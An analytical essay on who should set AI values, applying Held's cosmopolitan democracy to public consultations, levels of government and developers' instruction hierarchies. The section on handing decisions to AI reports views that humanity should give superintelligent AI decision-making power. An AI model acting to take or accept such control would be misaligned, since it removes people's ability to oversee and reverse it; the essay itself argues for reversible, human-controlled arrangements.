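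In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project held six Global Dialogues with over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries, using translation, AI facilitation and structured discussion. Its *Democracy and AI* reports widespread concern about fairness and misinformation, and a strong preference for systems that explain themselves and let people challenge their decisions. In its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, nearly half of participants wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps, and most placed the main responsibility on the companies that build it rather than on users or regulators.

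People in different countries also agreed that AI should vary from place to place. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum preferred agents adapted to their culture or region to standardised ones. So did the Americans and Indians in 2025, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they wanted users to tell an agent about their norms instead of having it guess from their location or language. This creates a difficulty for national governments as well as developers. For example, Nigeria's government may object if a Nigerian asks a chatbot to follow Dutch norms on assisted dying, even though these participants favoured letting users make such requests.

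Attitudes to AI differed widely between countries. After deliberating in 2024, 88.7% of Nigerian participants thought AI had a positive effect on their lives, compared with 63.8% of South Africans. Among Americans the figure was 54.4% in 2023 and 47.2% in a separate forum in 2025. Spain was the only country in the 2023 forum where a majority came to think chatbots would make people less lonely. In Germany, 38.9% did. A public that expects little companionship from chatbots might reasonably want stricter defaults on emotional attachment. The Collective Intelligence Project also found that preferences varied by region, culture and experience, and concluded that AI needs to accommodate several sets of values.

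People do agree, but mostly about how a system should treat its user. Nearly everyone can want explanations and still disagree about abortion. Averages can also obscure disagreement from a single country. If 3% of the people in OpenAI's consultation lived in one country and disagreed with the Model Spec every time, overall agreement would be only about 2.5 percentage points lower than if they had agreed as often as everyone else. Agreement can be hard to find even within one country. The Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives what counts as political bias in AI and reported a consensus of over 70%, which is encouraging but still leaves a substantial minority.

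At a forum in November 2025, 319 Americans discussed who should decide how people use AI glasses, which can record whatever the wearer sees. This is close to the question that divides Held from his critics. The percentages below, from Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), show how many of them supported each option after deliberation. Participants could support more than one.

| Who should decide | In public | At work or school | In private |
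|---|---|---|---|
| Users, guided by social norms | 67.9% | 49.4% | 83.5% |
| The workplace or school | – | 80.4% | – |
| Governments | 38.9% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| Companies | 23.9% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| The AI assistant | 19.6% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Nobody, because there should be no rules | 24.3% | 17.4% | 45.4% |

These Americans preferred that individuals decide at home and institutions decide at work, which resembles subsidiarity, although nobody had asked them about that principle. They gave companies little support in any setting. The forum covered one rather individualistic country and a device that mainly affects people nearby, so a forum on chatbots in Indonesia might reach different conclusions.

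### Who asks, who is missing and who can ask again

Cosmopolitan democrats would want to know who wrote the questions. Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all with many Meta users, and participants worked through a prepared list of proposals. An advisory committee checked the briefing material, which reduces the risk of bias within the list but does less to address the concern that the list omits the main issue. OpenAI selected the requests that people judged, and admitted that this shaped the feedback. Anthropic's experiment was more open, because participants wrote principles themselves. A global citizens' assembly would face the same problem, since somebody must choose its subject and its experts, whereas members of Held's elected assembly could raise their own subjects.

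All these exercises leave some people out. For Meta's 2023 forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels. About a third were interested in taking part, and fewer than one in ten did. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and consider them representative of each country. Weighting can correct for having too few older Brazilians, but not for having too few people who dislike online discussion, unless age and education predict that dislike. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that some teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI, and that most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor internet access. OpenAI's 2025 consultation required participants to read English, although many ChatGPT users mainly use another language.

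Leaving out non-users would also change the result. In Meta's 2023 forum, about 40% of participants had never used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, and they were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive. The two groups moved closer together as they talked. A consultation inside a chatbot, like the opening stage of Landemore's plan, would miss that conversation. Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. The comparison is fair up to a point, but women often had to campaign for decades for that correction, which is a good reason to include, from the start, a way to reopen the decision.

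None of the company exercises bound anyone. Ovadya and colleagues grade Meta's forums L1, and OpenAI's consultation fits the same grade because OpenAI's own reviewers decided what to accept. Meta's account of the 2025 forum lists what people wanted but no change that the six companies made as a result. The global AI constitution would not be legally binding either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She concedes that many governments violate it daily. Countries that refused to take part in the AI constitution might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. An earlier idea that Landemore developed with the philosopher John Tasioulas would have gone further. Democracy Without Borders describes it as a worldwide citizens' assembly that would join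 OpenAI's appointed board or replace it.

Participants have even less power to change a result later. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public. The Americans who had helped to write principles in 2023 had no procedure for objecting. A panel normally disbands, so its members don't get the chance that voters have to choose differently next time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues more broadly that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to enduring publics that shape collective behaviour.

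Defenders have a practical answer to most of these objections. Ovadya and colleagues would compare a consultation with what the organisation did before rather than with an ideal, much as Moravcsik compared international organisations with real democracies. By that standard, L1 improves on L0, and a company can learn from an L1 process how to run a better one. Consultation can also be made permanent. At L4, a new panel would meet whenever a set condition arose, and the Collective Intelligence Project plans to return to the same participants over time.

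They could add that elected bodies are not especially popular. In the Global Dialogues, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. This weakens any assumption that the public would welcome another parliament. It is also a problem for anyone who wants binding consultations, because a majority might use one to hand power to the AI systems that the consultation was supposed to control. Under Held's principle of autonomy, the majority could not give away other people's share in the decision.

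### Panels within a layered system

Citizens' assemblies can work alongside elected ones. Held left open whether a cross-section of the public might vote in the cross-border referendums he proposed, and choosing a panel by lot is one way to get one. Taiwan has shown how such a panel can work with a legislature.

In 2024, fraudulent advertisements that used AI to imitate well-known people were spreading in Taiwan. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what to do, and Tang says it then chose 447 people who matched the population statistically. They met online in groups of about ten, and members had to persuade the rest of their group before an idea could go forward. An AI system combined the groups' proposals into a package. By Tang's account, 85% of the participants agreed with the package and the others said they could live with it.

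The participants wanted advertisers to prove their identity, and platforms to pay for losses caused by unsigned advertisements. Tang recounts in an interview on archive.tw (2025) that the legislature passed two laws within months, although no party had a majority. Tang says impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. As the responsible minister, Tang has an interest in presenting this as a success, and the fall owes as much to the penalties as to the discussion. The division of labour is still instructive because the panel found terms that most people could accept, and elected legislators, whom voters could remove, made them binding.

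A regional parliament could similarly pass a framework law requiring chatbots to protect children, ask an assembly from its member countries to recommend what a chatbot should do when a child mentions suicide, and then vote on the recommendation. Developers' consultations would also be useful. OpenAI's method of showing people actual replies could reveal that a rule that sounds right in a statute produces answers nobody likes. The parliament would decide how to respond, so the company's control over the questions would matter less. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time to deliberate, and later review whether they had acted legitimately.

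Panels might also reflect how strongly a decision affects each person, which the simple count in the contraception dispute could not do. A random sample of a few hundred people might include nobody who had recently needed emergency contraception, but organisers can deliberately recruit more of those with most at stake. Tang says that Taiwan now does this for each category of AI risk by seeking out people whom that kind of system has harmed. People who object to contraception on moral grounds might also ask for extra places. A cosmopolitan democrat would want an elected body, not the developer, to decide whom to recruit, with Held's Boundary Court deciding if two bodies disagreed.

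## Which level would decide which value questions

Before an elected body can commission a panel or pass a framework law on chatbots, somebody must decide which elected body should handle the matter. Held proposed three tests for this in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995). He wrote them for public issues in general, so using them to assign questions about AI values to levels of government is an inference from his theory.

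### Held's three tests

- *Extensiveness.* Which groups of people does the issue significantly affect, within and across borders?
- *Intensity.* How severely does it affect each group, and does that justify national, regional or global action?
- *Comparative efficiency.* Is action at a higher level necessary, or could a lower level achieve the same aim adequately?

If a factory pollutes a river that flows from one country into another, and people in both drink the water, extensiveness points to a body that covers both countries. The intensity of the harm gives that body a strong reason to act if the pollution poisons wells, but a weak one if it only clouds the water a little. If the upstream country's courts reliably stop such factories, however, comparative efficiency leaves the matter with them. This last test comes close to what Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, calls a rebuttable presumption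 for the local, under which anyone who wants to centralise a task has to show why.

In 2003 Held placed housing, sanitation and policing with cities, regions or states, and the environment, world health and economic regulation with larger bodies. Hooghe, Marks and Schakel (2020), in *Multilevel Governance*, reach similar results by looking at externalities, meaning effects on people outside the deciding community. They assign health care and pensions to national governments, and highly infectious diseases to continental or global ones. Health appears at two levels because a hip operation affects one patient, while an epidemic crosses borders. Questions about AI are likely to fall at different levels too, so it makes more sense to sort particular questions than whole subjects. Neither list covers AI values, and nobody seems to have published one that does.

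The intensity test requires a scale, and Held's 2004 article *Democratic Accountability and Political Effectiveness from a Cosmopolitan Perspective* provides one by grading effects as strong, moderate or weak. A strong effect involves vital needs, such as health or housing, and can change how long people live. A moderate effect puts in question people's ability to take part in the economic, cultural or political life of their community. A weak effect changes lifestyles or consumer choices, such as clothes or music.

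A year later Held (2005), in *Principles of Cosmopolitan Order*, drew a similar line between "serious harm", which often has immediate life-and-death consequences, and "manifest harm", which leaves people without the means to play an active part in their community. He also seems to have raised the threshold for having a say in a decision. In 2003 the decision only had to affect someone non-trivially, but in 2005 he counted people as significantly affected when it had an impact on their capacity to meet their vital needs. Someone who finds a chatbot's relentless cheerfulness grating might have a say under the 2003 threshold, but would not under the 2005 one.

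Held did not give a formula for combining the tests. One reasonable method is to find the smallest area that contains nearly everyone with a strong or moderate stake, and then check whether bodies inside that area could handle the question on their own.

### Ten questions sorted by level

The table applies this method to ten value questions. Every grade and placement in it is an inference, and several could reasonably go elsewhere.

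| Question | People affected | Severity | Level indicated | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with mass-casualty weapons | Potentially everyone | Strong | Global | How many honest researchers to turn away |
| Human control over AI | Potentially everyone | Strong, if forecasts of very powerful AI are right | Global | The severity rests on forecasts |
| Discrimination | Job applicants, tenants and patients in every country | Moderate to strong | Global minimum, national detail | The groups at risk differ between countries |
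| Children's safety | Children and parents in every country | Strong for suicide, moderate for emotional attachment | Global minimum, national or local detail | Whether parents or public bodies should decide |
| Political even-handedness | Mainly voters in the country concerned | Moderate | National, within global rights | The governing party may gain from a biased rule |
| Disputed borders | People in the territory and in the countries that claim it | Strong where violence is likely, otherwise weak to moderate | A joint or regional body | The rival governments may refuse to share one |
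| Religious offence | Believers, critics and converts in many countries | Usually moderate | National, within global rights | Believers live on both sides of most borders |
| End-of-life advice | Patients and their families | Strong | National | A suicidal teenager may ask the same question |
| Minority languages | Speakers, often in several countries | Moderate, sometimes strong | A joint body for those countries | Who should pay |
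| Tone | The user | Weak | User, school or workplace | Some tones may encourage dependence |

The severity of an effect does not by itself move a question to a higher level of government. Honest advice matters a great deal to a dying patient, but it has little effect on people in other countries. Held also wanted ground rules that would let people who disagree about matters such as abortion, animal rights or voluntary euthanasia settle disputes fairly. He said his principles do not aim at a universal understanding on these matters. This supports leaving end-of-life advice to national legislatures, even though it affects individuals more strongly than most of the other questions do.

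Discrimination and children's safety are easier to assign to a level of government if the minimum standard is separated from the details. A global assembly could forbid AI systems to discriminate, but if it also listed the protected groups, members from outside India might forget caste, which matters a great deal there. For children's safety, Follesdal describes an old precedent that suggests how to divide up the details. The Confucian philosopher Mencius gave the family the first responsibility for people who could not look after themselves, followed by the community, and the ruler had to help only if both failed. Mencius also thought that rulers must not tax people so heavily that they could no longer perform these duties. A modern equivalent might give parents the first say over bedtime limits on chatbot use and require developers to provide controls that parents can use. This would work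 badly for a teenager whose parents are the problem, which is one reason to keep a minimum standard that no family can waive.

Political even-handedness looks like a national question, since a chatbot that favours one party in Brazil mainly harms Brazilian voters. But one side would have a majority in the parliament that made the rule, so it would be safer for an independent electoral commission to write it than a minister. The extensiveness test also causes problems for the largest countries. American elections have serious effects abroad, so someone who thinks New Zealanders deserved a say on French nuclear tests might conclude that they also deserve one on how chatbots describe American candidates to Americans. Most people would find that excessive, and the comparative efficiency test gives a reason to reject it, provided American institutions can keep the descriptions fair without help.

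There may be no suitable body to decide questions about disputed borders. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir, and no parliament represents the people of both countries. If each government made its own rule, chatbots could tell Indians and Pakistanis incompatible things about Kashmir, and Kashmiris would have little influence over either rule. Held's tests indicate that the two countries should decide together. That is correct, but it offers little help to a developer who needs an answer this month.

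Religious offence is hard to assign to a level for another reason. Believers may be scattered over several continents, as Archibugi noted, so extensiveness would favour a very large body. But a satirical poem that a chatbot writes for one user offends nobody else until the user publishes it, and national law can deal with publication. People who criticise or leave a religion also have a stake, sometimes a strong one, because they may face violence. Held argued that majorities should not be able to impose themselves arbitrarily on others. On that principle, a national rule might set the default for religious humour, but it could not make chatbots withhold arguments against a faith from someone who asked for them.

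### A rule on weapons

Suppose legislators must decide how far AI systems may answer questions that could help someone create a dangerous pathogen. A person in any country might ask, and an outbreak could reach people in every other country, including those who have never used a chatbot. The effect would be strong by Held's grading. He also gave priority to cases like this, in which people would suffer severe harm against their will and without their consent.

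Comparative efficiency is another reason to set this rule at the global level. If 190 countries required their developers' models to refuse such requests and three did not, an attacker could use a model from one of those three. Models that people can download weaken national rules further, because a copy works anywhere. The three governments would also have an incentive to stay lenient. A country with 1% of the world's population might suffer roughly 1% of the deaths in a pandemic that spread evenly, but it would keep all the income from the developers it attracted. Held himself put reducing the risks of chemical and biological warfare on the agenda of his global assembly.

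The assembly would still have to make a value judgement. In an invented example, experts estimate that a strict rule would stop nine in ten dangerous requests and refuse 20,000 legitimate ones a year, while a looser rule would stop seven in ten and refuse 1,000. The experts cannot show whether stopping another two in ten dangerous requests is worth refusing 19,000 more legitimate ones. Countries with large biotechnology industries would bear much of the burden of the strict rule, and countries with weak hospitals would bear much of the risk of the looser one. A global body could hear from both, whereas either kind of country acting alone would probably neglect the other's interests.

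National agencies could still decide which researchers should have wider access, because they know their own laboratories. But a government might approve its own secret weapons programme, so the assembly would need some way to inspect national approvals.

Statists could accept nearly all of this, because Held's tests indicate how large a territory a rule should cover but not whether it should come from a parliament, a treaty or an expert agency. Nearly every country has joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which governments negotiated without a world parliament. Because opposition to such weapons is widespread, a treaty with a competent agency might work as well as Held's assembly and take effect sooner.

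### Handing decisions to AI

Agreement is much weaker on human control over AI. In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies disagreed publicly over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios, an American news site, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

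Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Held's tests support something like Amodei's distinction, but under them the line depends on who bears the consequences. A town can decide for itself whether to let an AI system time its traffic lights, and it can reverse that decision next year. If a nuclear-armed state gives an AI system control of its missiles, it puts everyone at risk. A central bank that let AI set interest rates would fall in between, because a mistake could damage the country's trading partners. The comparative efficiency test also gives a reason for common rules. A government that keeps people in charge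 may fear that rivals with faster machines will gain an advantage, so each government may hand over more control to AI than it would like.

Held's framework also includes all later generations, whom none of the executives could consult. Held argued that the present generation can make decisions for them and should take particular care not to pre-empt their equal worth and agency. He had natural resources and the environment mainly in mind, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a transfer of power that nobody could reverse. It would limit what even a global majority could decide. The most defensible policy for a global body would therefore be to allow only transfers that people could later undo, though governments would disagree about which ones these were.

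The people who argued in November lead or work for companies based in California. They are entitled to their opinions, and their technical knowledge is valuable. But if the question is global, others should treat the companies' views as evidence, and the companies should not settle the matter in their training documents.

### A language spoken in three states

In an invented example, two million people in three neighbouring states speak a minority language that chatbots handle badly. A proposed rule would require chatbots to be as good at answering questions about health, law and public services in this language as in the national ones. Collecting recordings and texts and testing the answers would cost €10 million a year, which the states would pay from taxes.

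| State | Population | Speakers | Yearly cost per speaker if it pays alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60 million | 1.2 million | €8.33 |
| Middle | 30 million | 600,000 | €16.67 |
| Smallest | 10 million | 200,000 | €50 |
| All three together | 100 million | 2 million | €5 |

Speakers make up 2% of each state. If everyone else voted to save the money, the speakers would lose by 98 to 2 in each state's parliament and in a joint parliament of all three states. Moving the decision to a higher level would not help them as long as every vote counted equally.

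The intensity test changes the result. If all residents share the cost of the service equally, each pays ten cents a year, which is a weak effect for almost anyone. The effect is at least moderate for a speaker who cannot follow medical advice in the national language, and strong when her child has a fever at night. Even in money terms, the service is worth its cost if the average speaker gains more than €5 a year from it. Held's grades are a better guide than prices, because a poor speaker might be able to pay very little for something she badly needs.

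Under the 2005 definition, the rule significantly affects only the speakers, since ten cents does not threaten anybody's vital needs. They would then decide alone, and two million people could spend the money of 98 million others. The others would have a fair complaint, particularly if a dozen more language groups made similar requests. A reasonable compromise would let the three parliaments set the budget and the speakers decide how to use it. The parliaments would have to give reasons for refusing, and the small number of speakers would not be an adequate reason.

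The states should act together on grounds of comparative efficiency. The smallest would pay ten times as much per speaker alone as in a joint scheme. Each state also has a reason to wait for another to pay for the recordings, because developers can then use them everywhere. No global assembly needs to take part, since people outside the three states have almost no stake in the outcome.

The usual levels of government do not fit this group very well. Hooghe and colleagues describe an arrangement like a Russian doll, with local governments inside regional ones, regional inside national ones, and so on up to the whole world. *Types of Multi-level Governance* (2003) discusses an alternative, in which separate bodies with overlapping memberships handle separate tasks. In one version, each country chooses which bodies to join. In another, citizens themselves belong to public organisations that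 represent them on particular issues. A language council elected by speakers in all three states would be of the second type, and its members would remain citizens of their own states for everything else.

Three-fifths of the speakers live in the largest state, so they could use the council to impose their spelling on the 200,000 in the smallest. The council might avoid this by requiring chatbots to recognise every regional form and to reply in the user's own. It would also need the speakers' help in a way that a parliament seldom needs its voters', because few other people could tell whether an answer about insulin was correct. *The All Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* treats such work as politically important, and argues that inclusion should strengthen people's part in carrying out the practical tasks of global governance, as well as in discussion and voting.

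One of the three governments might see the language as a threat to national unity and refuse to take part. It could appeal to subsidiarity, arguing that language policy belongs to the state. Follesdal distinguishes versions of subsidiarity that protect the immunity of local units, including states, from versions that promote the interests of individuals. The government could rely on the first kind, but Follesdal finds those versions less convincing, partly because they put no limits on how a local authority treats its people. Held's theory is closer to the second kind, so under it a state could not use subsidiarity to justify keeping medical advice from its own citizens.

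### Why questions drift upwards

The ten placements are less tidy than they look, because each question concerns one kind of answer, while the same system gives all ten kinds in almost every country. If OpenAI changes ChatGPT's tone and only 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users feel more than a trivial effect, that is 12 million people, probably including some in most countries. Under Held's 2003 threshold, even tone could then become a matter for the global assembly.

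His 2005 threshold prevents this, since few people's vital needs depend on a chatbot's manner, but it may exclude too much. A chatbot that favours one political party does not endanger anyone's health or housing, so it affects vital needs only if political participation is one of them, and the 2005 definition leaves this unclear. The 2004 grades suit this case better because they class a threat to participation as a moderate effect.

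Another remedy is to separate effects that cross borders from effects that occur in many countries. On this view, only effects that cross borders need a global rule. Back pain is common worldwide, for example, but that alone doesn't justify regulating mattresses globally. The distinction depends, however, on whether developers can vary a system's behaviour by country. If they had to choose one answer for the whole world, that choice would affect both Dutch and Brazilian users, whether they wanted it or not.

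A presumption in favour of local decisions would also slow the drift, but Held's principle may not contain one. Follesdal treats the all-affected principle as an alternative to subsidiarity, and notes that Held called it "subsidiarity" in 2004. The two principles can give different results. Suppose a chatbot's advice on fasting affects Muslims in fifty countries, and each country could regulate it reasonably well. Under the all-affected principle, a body covering all fifty has at least as good a claim to decide as the national governments. Under Follesdal's presumption, the national governments would keep the decision because nobody has shown that they need help. Held's test of comparative efficiency would also leave it with them, so a court would have to apply that test strictly and not treat it as one of three considerations.

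Even a strict court would need to know a rule's aim. In the contraception dispute between a region and one of its states, the state was failing to give young women accurate information, as the regional parliament wanted, but was succeeding in its own aim of upholding its society's morals. Asking whether the lower level can achieve the aim does not help when the two levels have different aims. Follesdal reaches the same conclusion about European law. Judges can use subsidiarity to justify both the European Union's treaties and the separate European Convention on Human Rights, but the principle doesn't show which should prevail when market freedoms conflict with human rights.

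A deeper objection is that who is affected by a decision depends on its outcome, as the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Suppose a national parliament debates a bill requiring chatbots to describe a disputed valley as part of its territory. If the bill passes, it affects people in the neighbouring country, so they should have had a vote. If they vote and defeat it, nothing changes for them, so it seems they should not have had one. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible proposal might affect, which comes close to giving the whole world a vote on everything.

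Held's tests could avoid this result if officials considered only the foreseeable effects of actual proposals. The neighbours would then have a say on the bill before anyone knew the outcome. This is sensible, and courts make similar predictions when they decide who may object to a new airport. But it gives considerable influence to whoever words the proposal. The same change might look like a question for users if it is described as making a chatbot sound friendlier, and like a question for a health ministry if it is described as encouraging lonely people to keep talking.

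Lupel thought it would often be difficult to tell a national issue from a regional one, and he cited critics who feared that Held's scheme would concentrate extraordinary power in cosmopolitan judges. AI strengthens this concern, because a developer might raise hundreds of questions a year about which level should decide. Held accepted that people would always contest the boundaries between levels, but he preferred complicated disputes in a clear public framework to letting dominant states or market organisations settle them. Companies now decide most of these questions without a public hearing, so his argument is a good reason to have a Boundary Court, though it doesn't show that the court's answers could be trusted.

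### Affected by a rule or bound by it

The all-subjected principle avoids Goodin's circle. It holds that the people bound by a rule, rather than everyone affected by it, should have a say in it. A legislature can usually identify these people in advance, because its laws bind the people in its territory whichever bill it passes. The principle also fits existing democracies better. Taxpayers in the three states would keep their vote on the language budget however small their individual stakes.

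| Case | Who has a say under the all-affected principle | Who has a say under the all-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| A country's lenient law on weapons information | Everyone at risk, in any country | People subject to that country's law |
| An employer's use of AI to sort applications | Applicants as well as the employer | Applicants only if the sorting counts as a rule that binds them |
| A fixed rule in a behaviour document | Users and anyone their conversations seriously affect | Users, if the rule counts as binding on them |
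| A default that users can change | Anyone it significantly affects | Probably nobody outside the company |

The weapons case is the most damaging for the all-subjected principle, since people abroad could die because of a law on which they had no vote. Its defenders can reply that foreigners have a right not to suffer such harm, which a treaty or an international court could protect without giving them a vote. In the same way, I may have a right to stop my neighbour from flooding my cellar but no right to vote on his plumbing. This reply works where everybody agrees on what counts as harm, but it works less well for the choice between the strict and loose weapons rules, because people have to decide how much risk is acceptable before a court can say who has exceeded it.

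Whether the all-subjected principle gives users a say over behaviour documents depends on what it means to be bound. OpenAI's Model Spec is not a law, and users who dislike it can stop using OpenAI's models. On a strict reading it therefore binds no users, and the principle gives them no say. On a wider reading, a rule binds people when it fixes their options and they have no realistic way to avoid it. Fixed rules might then bind a large part of a worldwide public, while defaults that users can easily change would bind almost none of it. The public would therefore have a stronger claim to a say over fixed rules than over defaults, the reverse of OpenAI's 2025 consultation, where it had more influence over defaults.

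Erman and Furendal hold that who should have a say depends on why one values democracy, which helps explain why the two principles appeal to different people. Someone who values democracy because it protects people's interests has good reason to include everyone whose interests are at stake. Someone who values it because nobody should live under another's command will care more about who has to obey. Someone who values it for the quality of its decisions would include whoever has useful knowledge, such as nurses on questions of medical advice.

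*The All Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* defends the all-affected principle for global institutions because it bases inclusion on who is affected by power rather than on moral solidarity. This matters for AI because ChatGPT's users have very little in common beyond using it. If they needed a shared identity before they could make decisions together, as Kymlicka's argument suggests, they might have to wait a very long time.

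Neither principle is adequate for all ten questions. The all-affected principle works better for weapons and for human control over AI, where people cannot escape the consequences by staying in their own country. The all-subjected principle works better for political even-handedness, because it lets Brazilians decide how AI words its answers about Brazilian elections. A cosmopolitan democrat could use the all-affected principle to decide whether an issue should leave the national level, and the all-subjected principle to decide who elects the body that makes the rule. Held did not propose this combination, but it would preserve most of his placements and let fewer people claim a vote on other people's affairs.

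### Where no level has ruled

However the levels of government divide the work, they will leave most value questions unanswered. A parliament may pass a few laws on AI in a year, while a developer may have to settle hundreds of points for each new model. The model has to respond in some way when a user raises one of these points. Even refusing to answer isn't neutral, since it can leave a patient who asks about assisted dying without information.

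Constitutions deal with a similar problem by saying who holds the powers they do not mention. Follesdal notes that some leave these powers with the central authorities, which reverses the presumption of subsidiarity. If a global assembly held such powers, it would decide every question that nobody else had decided, so questions would move up to the global level because lower levels had neglected them. Leaving these powers with national governments also has problems, because some of them are unelected, and a government that has not considered a question has no answer to give a developer.

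Subsidiarity would favour the user, who is the most local decision-maker. This is attractive for tone and many other weak effects. But a system needs default settings, and many users never change them. Users also cannot speak for people outside the conversation, such as a tenant whose landlord asks a chatbot to assess her.

The developer sets the defaults now and will probably continue to, but in a cosmopolitan democracy it would do so as a caretaker. The theory seems to support letting the developer choose freely where effects are weak and requiring more of it as effects become more severe. For a moderate effect, it might have to publish the default with its reasons and invite the level of government concerned to replace it. For a strong effect, it might need approval first, or its default might lapse after a year unless a public body renewed it.

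When a default lapses, however, something has to replace it. People disagree about what counts as the more cautious setting, which would be the obvious replacement. A chatbot that says less about drug doses may protect someone who is suicidal but endanger a carer who has no doctor within fifty miles. It might be better to keep the existing default and automatically refer the question to a citizens' panel, so that a legislature's delay would not decide the matter.

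The caretaker would still have an advantage over the bodies that came after it. If a developer has let its chatbot act as an affectionate companion for two years, millions of people may have grown attached to it, and a parliament that bans the practice will hurt some of them. The first default changes whom the next decision affects, and how severely. Public bodies therefore have a reason to look early at features likely to create attachments, even if they are slow to deal with tone or formatting.

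A legislature may also be silent on a question deliberately. For example, it may have debated how chatbots should discuss religion and concluded that users should decide for themselves. A developer that treated this silence as a gap and filled it with its own firm rule would be overriding the legislature's decision. Legislatures could prevent such mistakes by recording which questions they have chosen to leave open and who should decide them.

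## Whether one AI system can follow values set at several levels

Suppose a global assembly has forbidden AI systems to help with biological weapons, the Dutch parliament has decided how chatbots should discuss assisted dying, and a school in Utrecht wants its chatbot to address pupils formally. One AI model then has to apply all three rules at the school, but only the first when it answers a question from Brazil. If it can't, many questions that Held's tests leave to national or local bodies will have to be decided globally.

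### How developers rank instructions

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI set out five ranks of instruction. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Business customers' instructions come third and users' requests fourth. Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and users can override them even by implication. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

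The model should collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction or that a later one of the same rank replaces. Text on a web page or in a quoted document normally has no authority, even if it contains commands. The ranking makes some rules fixed and others adjustable. For instance, OpenAI's policy against abusive replies ranks low enough that a user who asks for a mocking "roast" should get one.

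Mowshowitz compared the versions before and after the October 2026 revision and found this ranking fundamentally the same. However, OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root rank to user rank, so a user can now explicitly override it.

Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. It names three "principals" whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, its business customers and users. Mor and colleagues note that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of the other two. Anthropic sets a few hard constraints, but mostly it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out any sensible rule for itself. In its latest revision, OpenAI also asked for good judgment in unforeseen situations, although Mowshowitz thought the contrast between the two companies had, if anything, widened.

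In a layered system, OpenAI's approach gives a legislature a more obvious place to insert a rule. Anthropic's should cope better with cases the legislature overlooked, but legislators might not like a model weighing their rule against other considerations.

### No rank for a public

Neither company's ranking has a rank specifically for regional parliaments or town councils. The table compares OpenAI's ranks with the public levels of cosmopolitan democracy. The matches are inferences, since OpenAI did not design its ranks to correspond to these levels.

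| Public level | Nearest rank | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Root | Only OpenAI can write root rules |
| Regional and national | System | Only OpenAI can write these rules, and both levels would share one rank |
| Local | Business customer | A town has this rank only in a product it runs itself |
| Individual | User | The match is close |

The shared rank would cause trouble in the contraception dispute, where a regional parliament required chatbots to give information and a member state forbade it. If OpenAI entered both laws at system rank, the model would follow whichever came later in its instructions, and that order would have no democratic basis. If OpenAI entered both at root rank, its rule for conflicts between root principles would apply, and the model should default to inaction. The chatbot would then probably withhold the information, so the member state's ban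 would prevail before any court had ruled.

A public body can gain some authority over an AI model by becoming a customer. If a health ministry builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, its instructions take priority over those of the citizens who use it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a customer could even have the model argue against affirmative action. The ministry has no such authority over the ordinary ChatGPT that most of its citizens use.

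OpenAI could add regional and national publics to its ranking, because the ranking is a text that it trains its models to follow. But it would need a way to confirm that an instruction came from the parliament concerned. It would also need a ruling on which parliament's instructions take priority, which Held's Boundary Court could provide.

### Ways to vary a model by place

Computer scientists have studied part of this problem as pluralistic alignment, which means making AI serve people whose values differ. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions of it. A model can present the range of reasonable views in one reply, adopt a particular view on request, or give each answer as often as people in a population hold that view. OpenAI's neutral default on assisted dying is close to the first version. A layered system mostly needs the second, because where a Dutch rule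 applies, the model has to give the answer that the Dutch parliament chose.

The simplest way to make one AI system follow different local rules is to add an instruction based on the user's location. The developer works out the user's country from an account or network address and inserts hidden text containing the local rule. The developer can change this text within minutes, and legislators could inspect it. Early research found that such instructions had some effect. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues asked a model to answer survey questions from the perspective of a particular country. Its answers moved towards that population's, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably have the same effect. The following year, Yan Tao and colleagues found that naming a country or territory brought newer models' answers closer to survey results from that place in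 71–81% of cases. Models have improved greatly since then, but applying a statute to an individual is harder than imitating average opinion.

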